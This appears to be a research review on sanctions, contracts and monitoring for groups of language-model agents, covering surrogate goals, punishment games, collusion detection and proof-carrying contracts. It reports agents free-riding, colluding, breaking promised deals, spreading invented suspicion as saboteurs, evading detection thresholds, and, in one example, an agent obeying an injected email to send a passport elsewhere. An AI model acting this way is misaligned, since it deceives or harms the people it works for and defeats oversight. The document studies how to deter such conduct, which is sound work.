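Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 as a way to make threats harmless, given that some will still be made. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the agent leaves a local market. Bob can instruct the agent in advance to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to succeed, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses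 nothing.

Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal does not make Alice worse off, so she has no reason to resist it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how strong her bargaining position is, as he would if he offered her money to leave him alone. A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the players commit themselves that is guaranteed not to harm anyone.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can follow such an instruction. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they checked and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours in one version and to burn its own money in another. A third version of each scenario has a pointless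 threat, such as spending money on pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues used 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often the models gave in.

A model passes the main test if it gives in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one;
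- a three-step procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation, each in a separate conversation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned (given extra training) for the translation step;
- fine-tuning a model to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. One likely weakness of the prompt is that a model may be less inclined to give in when its input indicates that nobody will suffer. In the three-step procedure, the input for the model's decision doesn't mention surrogate goals.

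The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to see whether the models would start protecting money for its own sake. The three-step procedure changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when the models could reason before answering and by over 10 when they could not, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some standard ability tests, apparently because it made the model refuse to answer more often.

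The models tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many of the threats that the three-step procedure produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues wrote prompts to correct both tendencies. The ranking of the methods is therefore probably more informative than the exact rates.

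The scenarios were also simpler than most real disputes. The models could only give in or refuse, and each threat to burn money had an obvious counterpart. If Bob's agent could respond to hostile advertisements with its own campaign, the equivalent response to burning money would be unclear.

The experiments leave open whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat, because the scenarios fixed the threats in advance. If both threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to switch. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making Bob's agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this could hurt Bob if Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal. Alice also has to believe that the agent will keep the goal. Once she has threatened only to burn her own money, Bob would do better if his agent refused, so he then has a reason to remove the goal. Like any other precommitment,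 the surrogate goal must be one that Bob can't remove, and Alice must be able to see this.

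## How AI agents sanction and respond to sanctions in experiments

Researchers have begun to test sanctions on agents built on language models. They describe a game in a prompt, usually tell each agent to maximize its own score, and record what it does. In some experiments the agents can give up some of their own score to punish one another, and in others they can commit themselves before play begins.

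### Paying to punish

The usual test is a public-goods game with an extra stage. After seeing what everyone contributed, each player can pay 1 unit to make another player lose 3. Many people do so even though they gain nothing from it, and contributions rise.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran a game of this kind on language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) summarizes the results. Conventional models had contribution rates of 69 to 94 per cent, while reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had rates of 27 to 63 per cent and argued explicitly for free-riding. The reasoning models came from OpenAI's o1 and o3 series, so they may have differed from the others in more than their reasoning. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner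 comparison because it tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning on and off. When nothing enforced cooperation, the model nearly always defected in both settings.

Punishment can also fail to raise contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and compared their behaviour with published results from people. Four agents with 20 tokens each played ten rounds, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each player. The option to punish lowered the agents' final-round contributions at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, whereas it raises people's by about 12 tokens.

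The agents often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), players who contributed more received more punishment. At 32 billion, players who contributed less received more, and at the other two sizes contributions made almost no difference. Misdirected punishment can't fully explain why contributions fell, because they fell most at 3 billion parameters, where punishment hardly depended on contributions.

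Another possible reason is that the agents barely adjusted to what happened in the game. Human contributions decline over the rounds when nobody can punish, but the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose. Agents that don't change their behaviour when others treat them badly are hard to deter. Teo warns that the targeting pattern changed with the wording of the prompt, and that the software recorded any answer it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish.

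In an experiment that combined punishment with talk, larger models contributed more when they could talk, but they earned less. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, put four models in each group: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The game lasted ten rounds, and the pot was worth 1.6 times what the players put in. Talk raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 per cent but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Players who never contributed and never punished would have had 200 each.

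Under the rules of the game, the 71 per cent contribution rate in groups that could talk should have given each player about 285 before any punishment, so punishing and being punished lowered each player's payoff by about 158. In groups that could not talk, the reduction was about 73. These estimates are rough because one of the reported payoffs does not fit the rules. When Madmoun and Lahlou raised the multiplier to 4, groups that could talk contributed everything and averaged 480, though ten such rounds without punishment would have yielded 800.

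The groups with the lower multiplier contributed more than groups without talk, but they lost more from the punishments than they gained from contributing. This gave them the shared reason that renegotiation theory describes for canceling punishments.

All these agents knew exactly how contributions turned into payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), the agents have to learn this from experience. They share a renewable resource, vote on a norm written in ordinary language, and can give up some of their own payoff to punish others. When Gupta and colleagues ran the simulation with simple rule-following programs, cooperation faded after they switched punishment off. The language-model agents judge for themselves whether someone has broken the norm, so a breach is less certain to lead to a sanction.

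### A manager with the power to punish

When one agent is in charge of punishment, nobody can wait for someone else to do it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in groups of five over 20 rounds. The manager sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments and up to 10 on rewards. Each token comes out of the manager's own earnings and changes the target's payoff by three tokens.

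Seyedin and colleagues highlight Grok 3, which contributed in 16 per cent of cases with neither talk nor a manager, and in 100 per cent with a manager. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and Grok agents that could talk but had no manager already contributed in 95 per cent of cases. Qwen Plus rose from 0 to 62 per cent with talk alone, and contributed in 56 to 76 per cent of cases when a manager was added, depending on how the manager was chosen. Most of the improvement in single-model groups therefore seems to come from talk. These figures also count any contribution above zero as cooperation, which is a generous measure.

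Groups that mixed five of the six models give better evidence that a manager helps, because they could talk in both conditions. With an elected manager, every group cooperated in at least 99 per cent of cases. Without one, the groups that included Qwen cooperated in 80.5 to 90 per cent of cases, while the one group without Qwen still cooperated in 99.5 per cent. Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents also kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager. So an enforcer may matter mainly when more than one member of a group is inclined to free-ride.

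In another test, Seyedin and colleagues put a permanent manager from one model family over four workers from another. The managers punished and rewarded no one in any of the six pairings. Where everyone contributed, this is consistent with successful deterrence. But agents in the groups with Qwen workers sometimes contributed nothing, and the managers still did not punish, although no one had asked them to be lenient. Perhaps this was because punishing would have cost them tokens.

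All of these percentages are uncertain. Seyedin and colleagues ran the condition without talk or a manager in two experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of cases in one and 55.5 per cent in the other, so differences that large can evidently arise without any change in the rules.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The broadest comparison of punishment with commitment is CoopEval. Tewolde and colleagues used six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The agents made more than 50,000 decisions in four social dilemmas:

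- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public-goods game with three players;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both receive the lower one, but the player who named it gets 2 extra and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

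The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated selection, which is explained below.

| Mechanism | How it works | All six agents equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agents play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same agents play again with probability 0.8 after each round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
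| Reputation, short record | Partners change each round, and agents see a partner's recent games | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | Agents also see the recent games of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Agents can let a mediator with published rules act for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Agents can agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 0.80 | 1.00 |

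Before playing with a mediator or a contract, each agent drafts a proposal and all of them vote on which one to use, so one good draft is enough for the whole group. In most of the games, some proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The contracts were also usually well designed. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the draft contracts made cooperating at least as good for an agent as defecting, whatever the others did.

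A contract also makes each agent's decision easy. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to the other player. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1 whatever the other player does, so the agents don't have to predict each other.

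This contract would also be renegotiation-proof, because the player who is owed money would lose by cancelling the debt. Tewolde and colleagues did not test this, since their agents could not reopen a contract once it was in force.

Mediation did slightly worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to hand their decision to the mediator, even when that was the best choice. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but then chose one at random to "stay unpredictable".

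When the game is repeated, the agents have to do the punishing themselves. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain cooperation, but their proof relies on grim trigger, which agents who could talk would want to abandon after a defection. A milder threat is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gains the offender 1 in the current round, and a one-period penance lowers the offender's payoff by 2 in the next, so the penance deters defection whenever the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

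Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed every round. An agent then has to punish or reward partners for what they did to others, and the models punished defection but did not reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. An agent therefore gains little by building a good record. Many agents also began by defecting, which gave their next partners a reason to defect too.

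Some results do not fit a simple account of incentives. Under reputation, agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should weaken every threat. Under repetition, changing the probability of another round between 0.7 and 0.9 made no difference, which is consistent with the theory because all the values tested were above the threshold of 1/2. Teo's results with small models suggest that agents may instead react to the kind of game they recognize rather than to its details. The largest Qwen 2.5 model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it kept contributing in the last round of a game with a known end.

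To study selection, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six agents and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative agents, such as GPT-4o. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the agents that defected or misunderstood the rules, because the remaining agents earned more by cooperating with one another.

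The near-perfect scores after selection show that defectors could not prosper among these six agents. But selection changes only how common each agent is, not how it behaves, so the scores don't show what would happen if someone trained a new agent to exploit the others.

### Sanctions in a simulated market

Ng and Shen's results are less favourable to contracts. In their July 2026 simulation, 18 agents built on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and have to barter for the other two. An agent that accepts a trade can take the goods and deliver nothing. After the first 50 rounds, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheat, 4 at first and 16 by the end. The table shows how much the average honest agent earned under each of eight sets of rules.

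| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no cheating programs | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheating programs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
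| Voluntary sanctions | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Voluntary sanctions again let an agent spend 1 to make another lose 3. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to second-order free-riding, in which each agent leaves punishment to others. That explanation seems incomplete. If nobody had punished, the agents should have earned about as much as with talk alone, but they earned 41 per cent less even before the cheating programs arrived. They may have punished each other too much, as in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, or traded less to avoid punishment.

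Under the automatic system, a program checks for frequent cheating and other warning signs, then issues warnings, fines and finally a three-round suspension, without any agent deciding whether to punish. Honest agents earned no less in the first 50 rounds under this system than with talk alone, and the system kept their earnings steady as cheating programs joined.

Contracts failed mainly because agents didn't use them. In CoopEval, agents vote once on the terms for a whole game, but in the market each pair has to propose, review and sign a contract for every trade. The agents completed 2,717 trades under these rules, compared to 12,563 with talk alone. Of the contracts that came due, 21 per cent were breached despite a penalty of 6 payable to the victim. The programs that always cheat probably committed some of the breaches.

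Mediation took a single step. If both sides handed a trade to the mediator, neither could cheat, so there was nothing to punish. Ng and Shen then replaced the cheating programs with language-model saboteurs and rewrote their instructions six times to make the saboteurs more harmful. The most damaging version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent by spreading suspicion among them, pointing to real trades and inventing bad motives for them.

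These comparisons use one run each. The first version of the saboteurs' instructions raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent, which suggests that chance could move the results by about as much as the most damaging attack did. The gap between mediation and voluntary sanctions is too large for chance to explain easily, but the 6.5 per cent gap between automatic fines and talk alone could be due to chance.

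### Agreeing to a penalty in advance

Agents may be more willing to adopt a harsh rule than to apply it to someone they can name. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied five agents who share a fishery and write their own laws as short programs. A checker shows what each law would do, the agents vote, and any law that passes runs automatically every round. In the hardest version, the fish can't feed all five, so the group may have to remove a member to survive.

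The agents often proposed such removals but seldom passed them. To find out why, Rehm had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, vote on versions of one removal law. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the removal took effect at once and the preview named the victim. It passed 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed no victim. The gap remained when the voters could read the full program, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.

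The victims in this experiment had done nothing wrong, and agents may be less reluctant to remove an offender. Still, the result suggests that a group could approve a penalty in advance and then vote it down when it falls due. If so, it matters a lot whether the penalty runs automatically or needs another vote. When a single agent decided instead of a vote, its removal laws always took effect, but only 15 per cent of the groups got through all the rounds without anyone starving.

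### Programs that learn without talking

AI agents can punish each other without using language. Pricing algorithms can learn by trial and error which price to charge after each move by a rival. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that simple learning algorithms can learn to collude in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when they play against copies of themselves.

Algorithms that cannot communicate cannot renegotiate in the theory's sense. If two of them have learned to answer a price cut with several periods of low prices, neither can propose skipping the price war. They return to high prices when their learned rules lead them back. The relevant test for such algorithms is therefore subgame perfection, not renegotiation-proofness, unless the firms that own them can talk to each other and reset them.

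Contracts between learning programs also predate language-model agents. In 2022, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues let programs that learn by trial and error agree on payments tied to their actions. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some versions of these contracts rule out wasteful equilibria but can divide the gains very unequally. Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that players still fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if each can commit to payments without the other's consent, which is why CoopEval asks agents to accept a contract before it takes effect.

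### A test for pardons

None of these experiments has a stage where agents can agree on a pardon between a defection and its punishment. In CoopEval's repeated games, agents react only to each other's past actions. Madmoun and Lahlou compare groups with and without communication, but they don't compare communication before a defection with communication after one. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, agents send messages before contributing, and the manager punishes as soon as it sees the contributions.

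Agents could have bargained over punishment in some of these settings. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, candidates for manager privately offered favours for votes, which could include leniency. Voters would have little reason to trust such promises, since agents kept only 18 per cent of the deals that could be traced. In Ng and Shen's market, when a complaint succeeds, the cheater loses 5 and the victim gains 2 after the filing fee. Both would do better if the cheater instead privately gave the victim goods worth between 2 and 5. Agents could message each other throughout, but Ng and Shen report no such settlements.

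A direct test could have agents play Cooper and Kühn's two-period pricing game, with free chat before the first period. Between the periods, one group would chat freely and another would exchange price proposals, as in the improved version suggested for people. The test would also need a third group that gets no messages between the periods, and a fourth that can chat freely but has a program that carries out whatever punishment the agents agreed on at the start.

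If renegotiation theory holds for AI agents, those that can exchange messages between periods of the game should cheat more than those that can't, because they can agree to skip the punishment. The exception is when a program carries out the punishment automatically. An agent that cares only about its score has no reason to mind being reproached, but a model trained on human writing might act as if it minded. In that case, free chat, which allows reproaches, would protect cooperation better than messages limited to price proposals.

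Experimenters can also script one agent to cheat, which is hard to do with people, so that every game requires a decision about whether to forgive. They can use unscripted games to measure how often agents cheat. They should change the story and the payoffs between runs, in case the models recognize the experiment. The agents would also need a record of their earlier games, because the students took several rounds to learn how to make threats.

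A repeated prisoner's dilemma would test whether agents are more likely to carry out a renegotiation-proof punishment than one that isn't. Half the pairs would start with an agreement to use grim trigger and half with an agreement to use a one-period penance, and all could talk after a defection. With CoopEval's payoffs and a 0.8 chance of another round, the victim would get an average of 2 per round from a pardon, 1 from grim trigger and 2.2 from penance. The victim should therefore agree to drop grim trigger but insist on penance. Some models may forgive in both cases, since Tewolde and colleagues cite a finding by Fontana and colleagues (2025) that earlier language models were more forgiving than people in this game. Even a renegotiation-proof punishment will not deter defection if the victim gives it up when enforcing it would leave the victim better off.

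## Designing sanctions for groups of AI agents

Suppose five firms each supply an AI agent to help compile a product database for a client every week. Each agent prepares one fifth of the records. A sixth company, the operator, runs the platform and merges the parts. The client tests the merged database and pays 120 for each fifth of it that is sound, but can't tell which agent prepared which records. The operator keeps 20 of every 120, and the five firms share the rest equally. A sound part costs a firm 40 in computing, and a careless one costs 10.

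If all five agents do sound work, each firm receives 100 and keeps 60. If one agent is careless, its firm saves 30 in computing and loses 20 from its share of the payment, so it gains 10. The other four firms lose 20 each, and so does the operator. Every firm has the same incentive, but if all five agents were careless, the client would pay nothing and each firm would end up with a net loss of 10.

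### What counts as a breach

An agreement to "do good work" is hard to enforce because the firms can argue about what it means. A better rule describes a result that a program can check. For example, a part is in breach if more than 5 of 200 randomly chosen records differ from the suppliers' documents. The operator keeps a copy of each part with the agent's digital signature before merging the parts, and a program checks a random half of them.

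The agent that delivers a bad part may not have caused the problem. If agent B sorts products into categories that agent A drew up, an error by A can spoil B's records. The program therefore needs a record of what each agent received as well as what it delivered. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recommend that platforms log agents' messages, actions and use of shared memory from the start. They warn that tracing a joint outcome to one agent can be hard even with good records, and they call this the attribution problem.

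Agents may also learn exactly how much they can cheat without triggering a response. In Ng and Shen's simulated market, the automatic system reacted when an agent cheated in more than 40 per cent of its recent trades, or cheated the same partner three times in five rounds. An agent that cheated in two trades out of five, each time with a different partner, would have triggered neither rule. In the database scheme, by contrast, every bad part the program finds counts as a breach.

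The program checks only half of the parts, so a sanction must cost a careless firm more than 20 to outweigh the gain of 10. A sanction of 40 leaves some margin.

### Who gains from each sanction

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against cartels into five groups: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance. They propose an equivalent of each for AI systems. Their sanctions include lowering an agent's score or reward, taking away tools or communication channels, and excluding it from the platform. Exclusion can mean limiting the agent to low-value work, removing it temporarily or barring it permanently. These proposals are untested, but most would work against a careless agent as well as a colluding one.

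The mapping focuses mainly on how a sanction affects the offender, but whether the group will carry it out depends on how it affects everyone else. The table applies five sanctions to the database job.

| Sanction | Careless firm loses | Who gains | Who else loses | Price of a pardon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine or deposit of 40, paid to the other four firms | 40 | The other four, 10 each | Nobody | At least 40 |
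| Deposit of 40, destroyed | 40 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Next week's part given to another agent | 60 | That agent's firm, 60 | Nobody | At least 60 |
| Reduced permissions for four weeks | 40 | Nobody | The operator, 20 | Nothing |
| Exclusion for four weeks, with no replacement | 240 | Nobody | The operator, 80 | Nothing |

A fine paid to the other firms transfers money without wasting any, like the efficient fines players negotiate in games with side payments. The four recipients have no reason to waive the fine for less than it is worth to them. A deposit paid in advance has the same effect and still works if the careless firm refuses to pay or leaves the platform.

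Paying the fine to the other firms also reduces the effect of false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, an honest firm pays an average of 0.8 a week in undeserved fines, but it receives the same average amount from the undeserved fines of the other four. However, each firm gains when the program accuses another, so none of them should run the checks.

Giving the offender's next part to another agent works if that agent has the capacity. If agent B can prepare a second part for 40, its firm receives the careless firm's share of 100 and gains 60. If the extra part would cost more than 100, B's firm would rather decline, so the operator should find a willing substitute before anyone breaks the rules.

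With reduced permissions, the agent can no longer write directly to the database, so the operator reviews each of the agent's parts. This costs the operator 5 a week and the firm 10 a week in delays, but catching and repairing a bad part saves the operator's commission of 20. The operator will therefore keep the restriction as long as it expects more than one part in four to be bad, and will have a reason to lift it once it trusts the agent again.

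### Why exclusion is likely to be waived

A four-week exclusion is by far the harshest sanction in the table, but while it lasts the operator loses the agent's output and, with it, 20 a week. The client also goes without a fifth of the database. The operator would therefore let the agent back in for free, and the careless firm would pay to return. The other four firms still earn 60 each, because they share a smaller payment among fewer firms, but they would want the agent back too if the client accepted only complete databases.

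The operator's decision depends on how it expects the agent to behave. If the agent would keep delivering careless work, keeping it earns the operator nothing, and excluding it raises the other firms' earnings from 40 to 60 each. The group then excludes the agent to protect itself and has no reason to readmit it. But an agent that would do sound work on its return is worth readmitting. A firm that can convincingly claim it has repaired its agent can therefore expect a pardon, and if it foresees this, the threat of exclusion won't deter it from letting the agent deliver a careless part the first time.

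Ng and Shen's market fits the first half of this argument. Honest agents did comparatively well when they could cut their links to cheats, and the cheats were programs that would never have reformed. The second half is a prediction from the payoffs, which the market did not test because a program with no income of its own to lose imposed the suspensions.

A stand-by agent from another firm would make exclusion more credible. Its firm would earn 60 a week from the vacant part and would object to a pardon, while the operator would lose nothing. People also find it easier to exclude an offender when they have alternatives. Idowu and colleagues cite the World Bank, which barred the company Colas Madagascar for two years over collusion and fraud in an airport project. A lender that can turn to other contractors gives up little by barring one.

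### Execution, appeals and the way back

For the database job, the best first sanction is to take 40 from the offending firm's deposit and give it to the other four firms. A program should collect the money, because the language models in Rehm's fishery experiment approved a harsh law more readily in advance than when it was about to be applied to someone they could name. Each firm deposits 80 before it starts, and the program takes 40 when a check finds a bad part. The program holds the money for a week so that the firm can appeal, then pays it to the others.

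To win an appeal, the firm must show that the records in the sample match the suppliers' documents, or that faulty inputs caused the errors. The other four firms shouldn't judge the appeal, because they gain from the fine. The operator shouldn't either, since it may want to keep the firm's goodwill. An outside reviewer can rerun the check for a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Idowu and colleagues similarly recommend that the people who tune agents for performance not control the detection thresholds or the triggers for sanctions.

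The scheme doesn't need to forbid pardons, because the four recipients would charge at least 40 for one.

After a breach, the program checks every part from that firm until four in a row have passed, and the firm pays for the extra checks. This raises the chance of detection from half to nearly certain, which deters a firm that expects to get away with it more than doubling the fine would. The agent keeps working during this probation, so the operator and the client have no reason to cut it short. A second breach during probation costs 80, the full amount the other firms lose from a bad part. After a third, the stand-by agent takes over.

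### Governance graphs

A governance graph is a published set of rules that lists every standing an agent can have and every event that can change it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested one on language models that ran rival firms. Two programs enforce the rules in three steps:

1. The Oracle, which detects offences, compares public market data with fixed thresholds and opens a case when it finds signs of collusion.
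2. The published rules select a sanction based on the evidence and the firm's current standing.
3. The Controller, which enforces, confirms that the graph allows the sanction, applies it and adds it to a permanent log.

A firm in good standing first gets a warning with no fine. If the signs of collusion persist, it pays fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step is to suspend it from the market for a fixed time, such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expire. A firm can also earn a credit with two rounds of better conduct and use it to lower its fine level.

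The graph has no step for a negotiated pardon, so the Controller can't accept an offer from a firm that wants to escape a fine. A firm returns to good standing by waiting or by changing its behaviour.

In the experiment, two firms repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could not send each other messages, but they could collude by each taking over one product. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash run the firms, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They compared the graph with a market that had no rules and with one where the prompt simply prohibited collusion, running each version 90 times.

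| Rules | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Governance graph | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the score for all six pairings of models. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

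Enforcement may not explain the whole difference. Firms under the graph received a notice every round with their current standing and advice to diversify, while firms under the prohibition saw the same text each time. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. The collusion score depends on how far each firm specializes and how far one firm dominates each product, which are two of the four signals the Oracle monitors. Firms could improve their score by producing some of both products while still keeping total output low. Average profit fell by 16 per cent, and the fines account for part of that fall.

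Over the 90 runs, the Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused another 244 requests for suspension because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for long enough. These refusals followed the published rules, so we can't infer from them whether a human operator would have relented.

This experiment concerns firms that cooperated too much. Ng and Shen addressed the opposite problem, too little cooperation, by adapting the graph into the automatic fines and suspensions they tested in their market.

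For the database job, a first warning without a fine would leave a loophole. Suppose a warning expires after six weeks of sound work. A firm could let its agent be careless until the first warning, have it work carefully for six weeks and then start again. With half of the parts checked, this allows an average of two careless parts per cycle. In each cycle, the firm would gain 20 without paying a fine, and the other four would lose 160 between them. The first breach should therefore carry a fine of 40. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention such cycles among the loopholes that designers need to test for.

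### Proof-carrying contracts

A sanction works only if somebody is willing to impose it after the breach. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) avoids that problem by blocking the breach. An agent works inside a controlled environment called the Airlock and must supply a mathematical proof that each tool use respects the contract. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid. Otherwise, the agent can try again.

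The Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent has to prove, so the agent can't choose an easier one. In simplified form, the statement is:

for every current situation that the agent cannot rule out, and every situation that the action could lead to, the terms of the contract hold.

Such a proof may be hard to find but is easy to check, so the agent can use any method or any other AI system to find one, and neither side has to trust the method or system it used.

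Their main example is a travel contract. A family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets three conditions that must hold at every moment:

- Total spending, including fees, stays within 2,000 euros.
- The agency's agent sends the family's passport only to the consulate.
- Every hotel it books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

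The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro fee for the agency. Since no formula can determine whether a hotel is good, both sides agree in advance on a language model to rate hotels from photos and reviews, and on the prompt it will be given.

In the example, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating, and the hotel gets a 5. The agent asks again and gets the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, and the Airlock blocks it. The Airlock also withholds the fee while the visa is pending. Once the consulate has granted the visa and the agent has booked all three nights, the agent can prove that the job is complete,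 and the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the fee.

Neither side has to punish the other in this arrangement, so a pardon can't weaken it. The agency receives the fee only if it has earned it, and the family can't withhold it in that case. The drawback is rigidity, since both sides might have preferred a later deadline if the visa arrived on day 31.

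An Airlock can block forbidden actions but can't force an agent to act, so it deals with idleness by withholding payment. In the database job, the client could replace the shared payment with five separate ones and release 100 to a firm only when its agent's part passes the check. A careless agent would then earn its firm nothing and cost it 10. Even if the check passed half of all bad parts, careless work would net a firm 40 on average, compared with 60 for sound work, so the firms would need no fines.

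This solution depends on judging each part separately, and Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out their system only for one agent under one contract. They leave agents that share resources to a second paper. If two agents draw on a common budget of 500, either could spend 300, but not both. Each agent's proof would have to allow for whatever the other might spend, so the Airlock might have to refuse both. Giving each agent 250 would solve this, but neither could then use what the other left over.

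The guarantee also holds only if the contract and the tool descriptions are correct. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. A hotel might charge more than its booking system quoted, or write its description to get a better rating from the model that evaluates it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that deposits or insurance could cover such failures but do not work out the details. They have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time to do useful work.

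### Whether a fine matters to an agent

Fines deter people because people want to keep their money. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that human sanctions work through a person's body, assets and feelings, none of which an AI agent has in the usual sense, so a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on what the agent does next.

The governance-graph experiment is some evidence against this claim. The agents owned nothing, but their prompts told them to maximize profit and reported their fines, and they colluded less. An agent can respond to a fine if its goal includes the money and it knows the rules. An agent told only to finish quickly may ignore the fine. In the database job, the fine would then have to influence the firm, which can change the agent's instructions or replace the agent. Until the firm does so, the other four lose 80 a week, which is a good reason to make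 repeated breaches more expensive.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes giving AI agents resources they could lose. In its "algorithmic corporation", people own the company but AI agents run it, and the company holds the money and computing power that the agents need for their goals. Paying damages would leave the agents with fewer resources, so competent agents would avoid causing harm even if they didn't care about the law. This assumes that the agents plan far enough ahead to value those resources.

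A simpler option is to give each agent a fund for paying fines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares this to the peculium of Roman law, a fund that capped its owner's liability for what someone else did with it. The cap weakens deterrence when the fund runs low. If an agent's fund has fallen to 15, a fine of 40 can take only 15. At a detection rate of one half, the agent expects to lose 7.5 from a breach that gains 10. Firms should therefore have to top up the fund before their agents start the next job.

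### Copies, new identities and retraining

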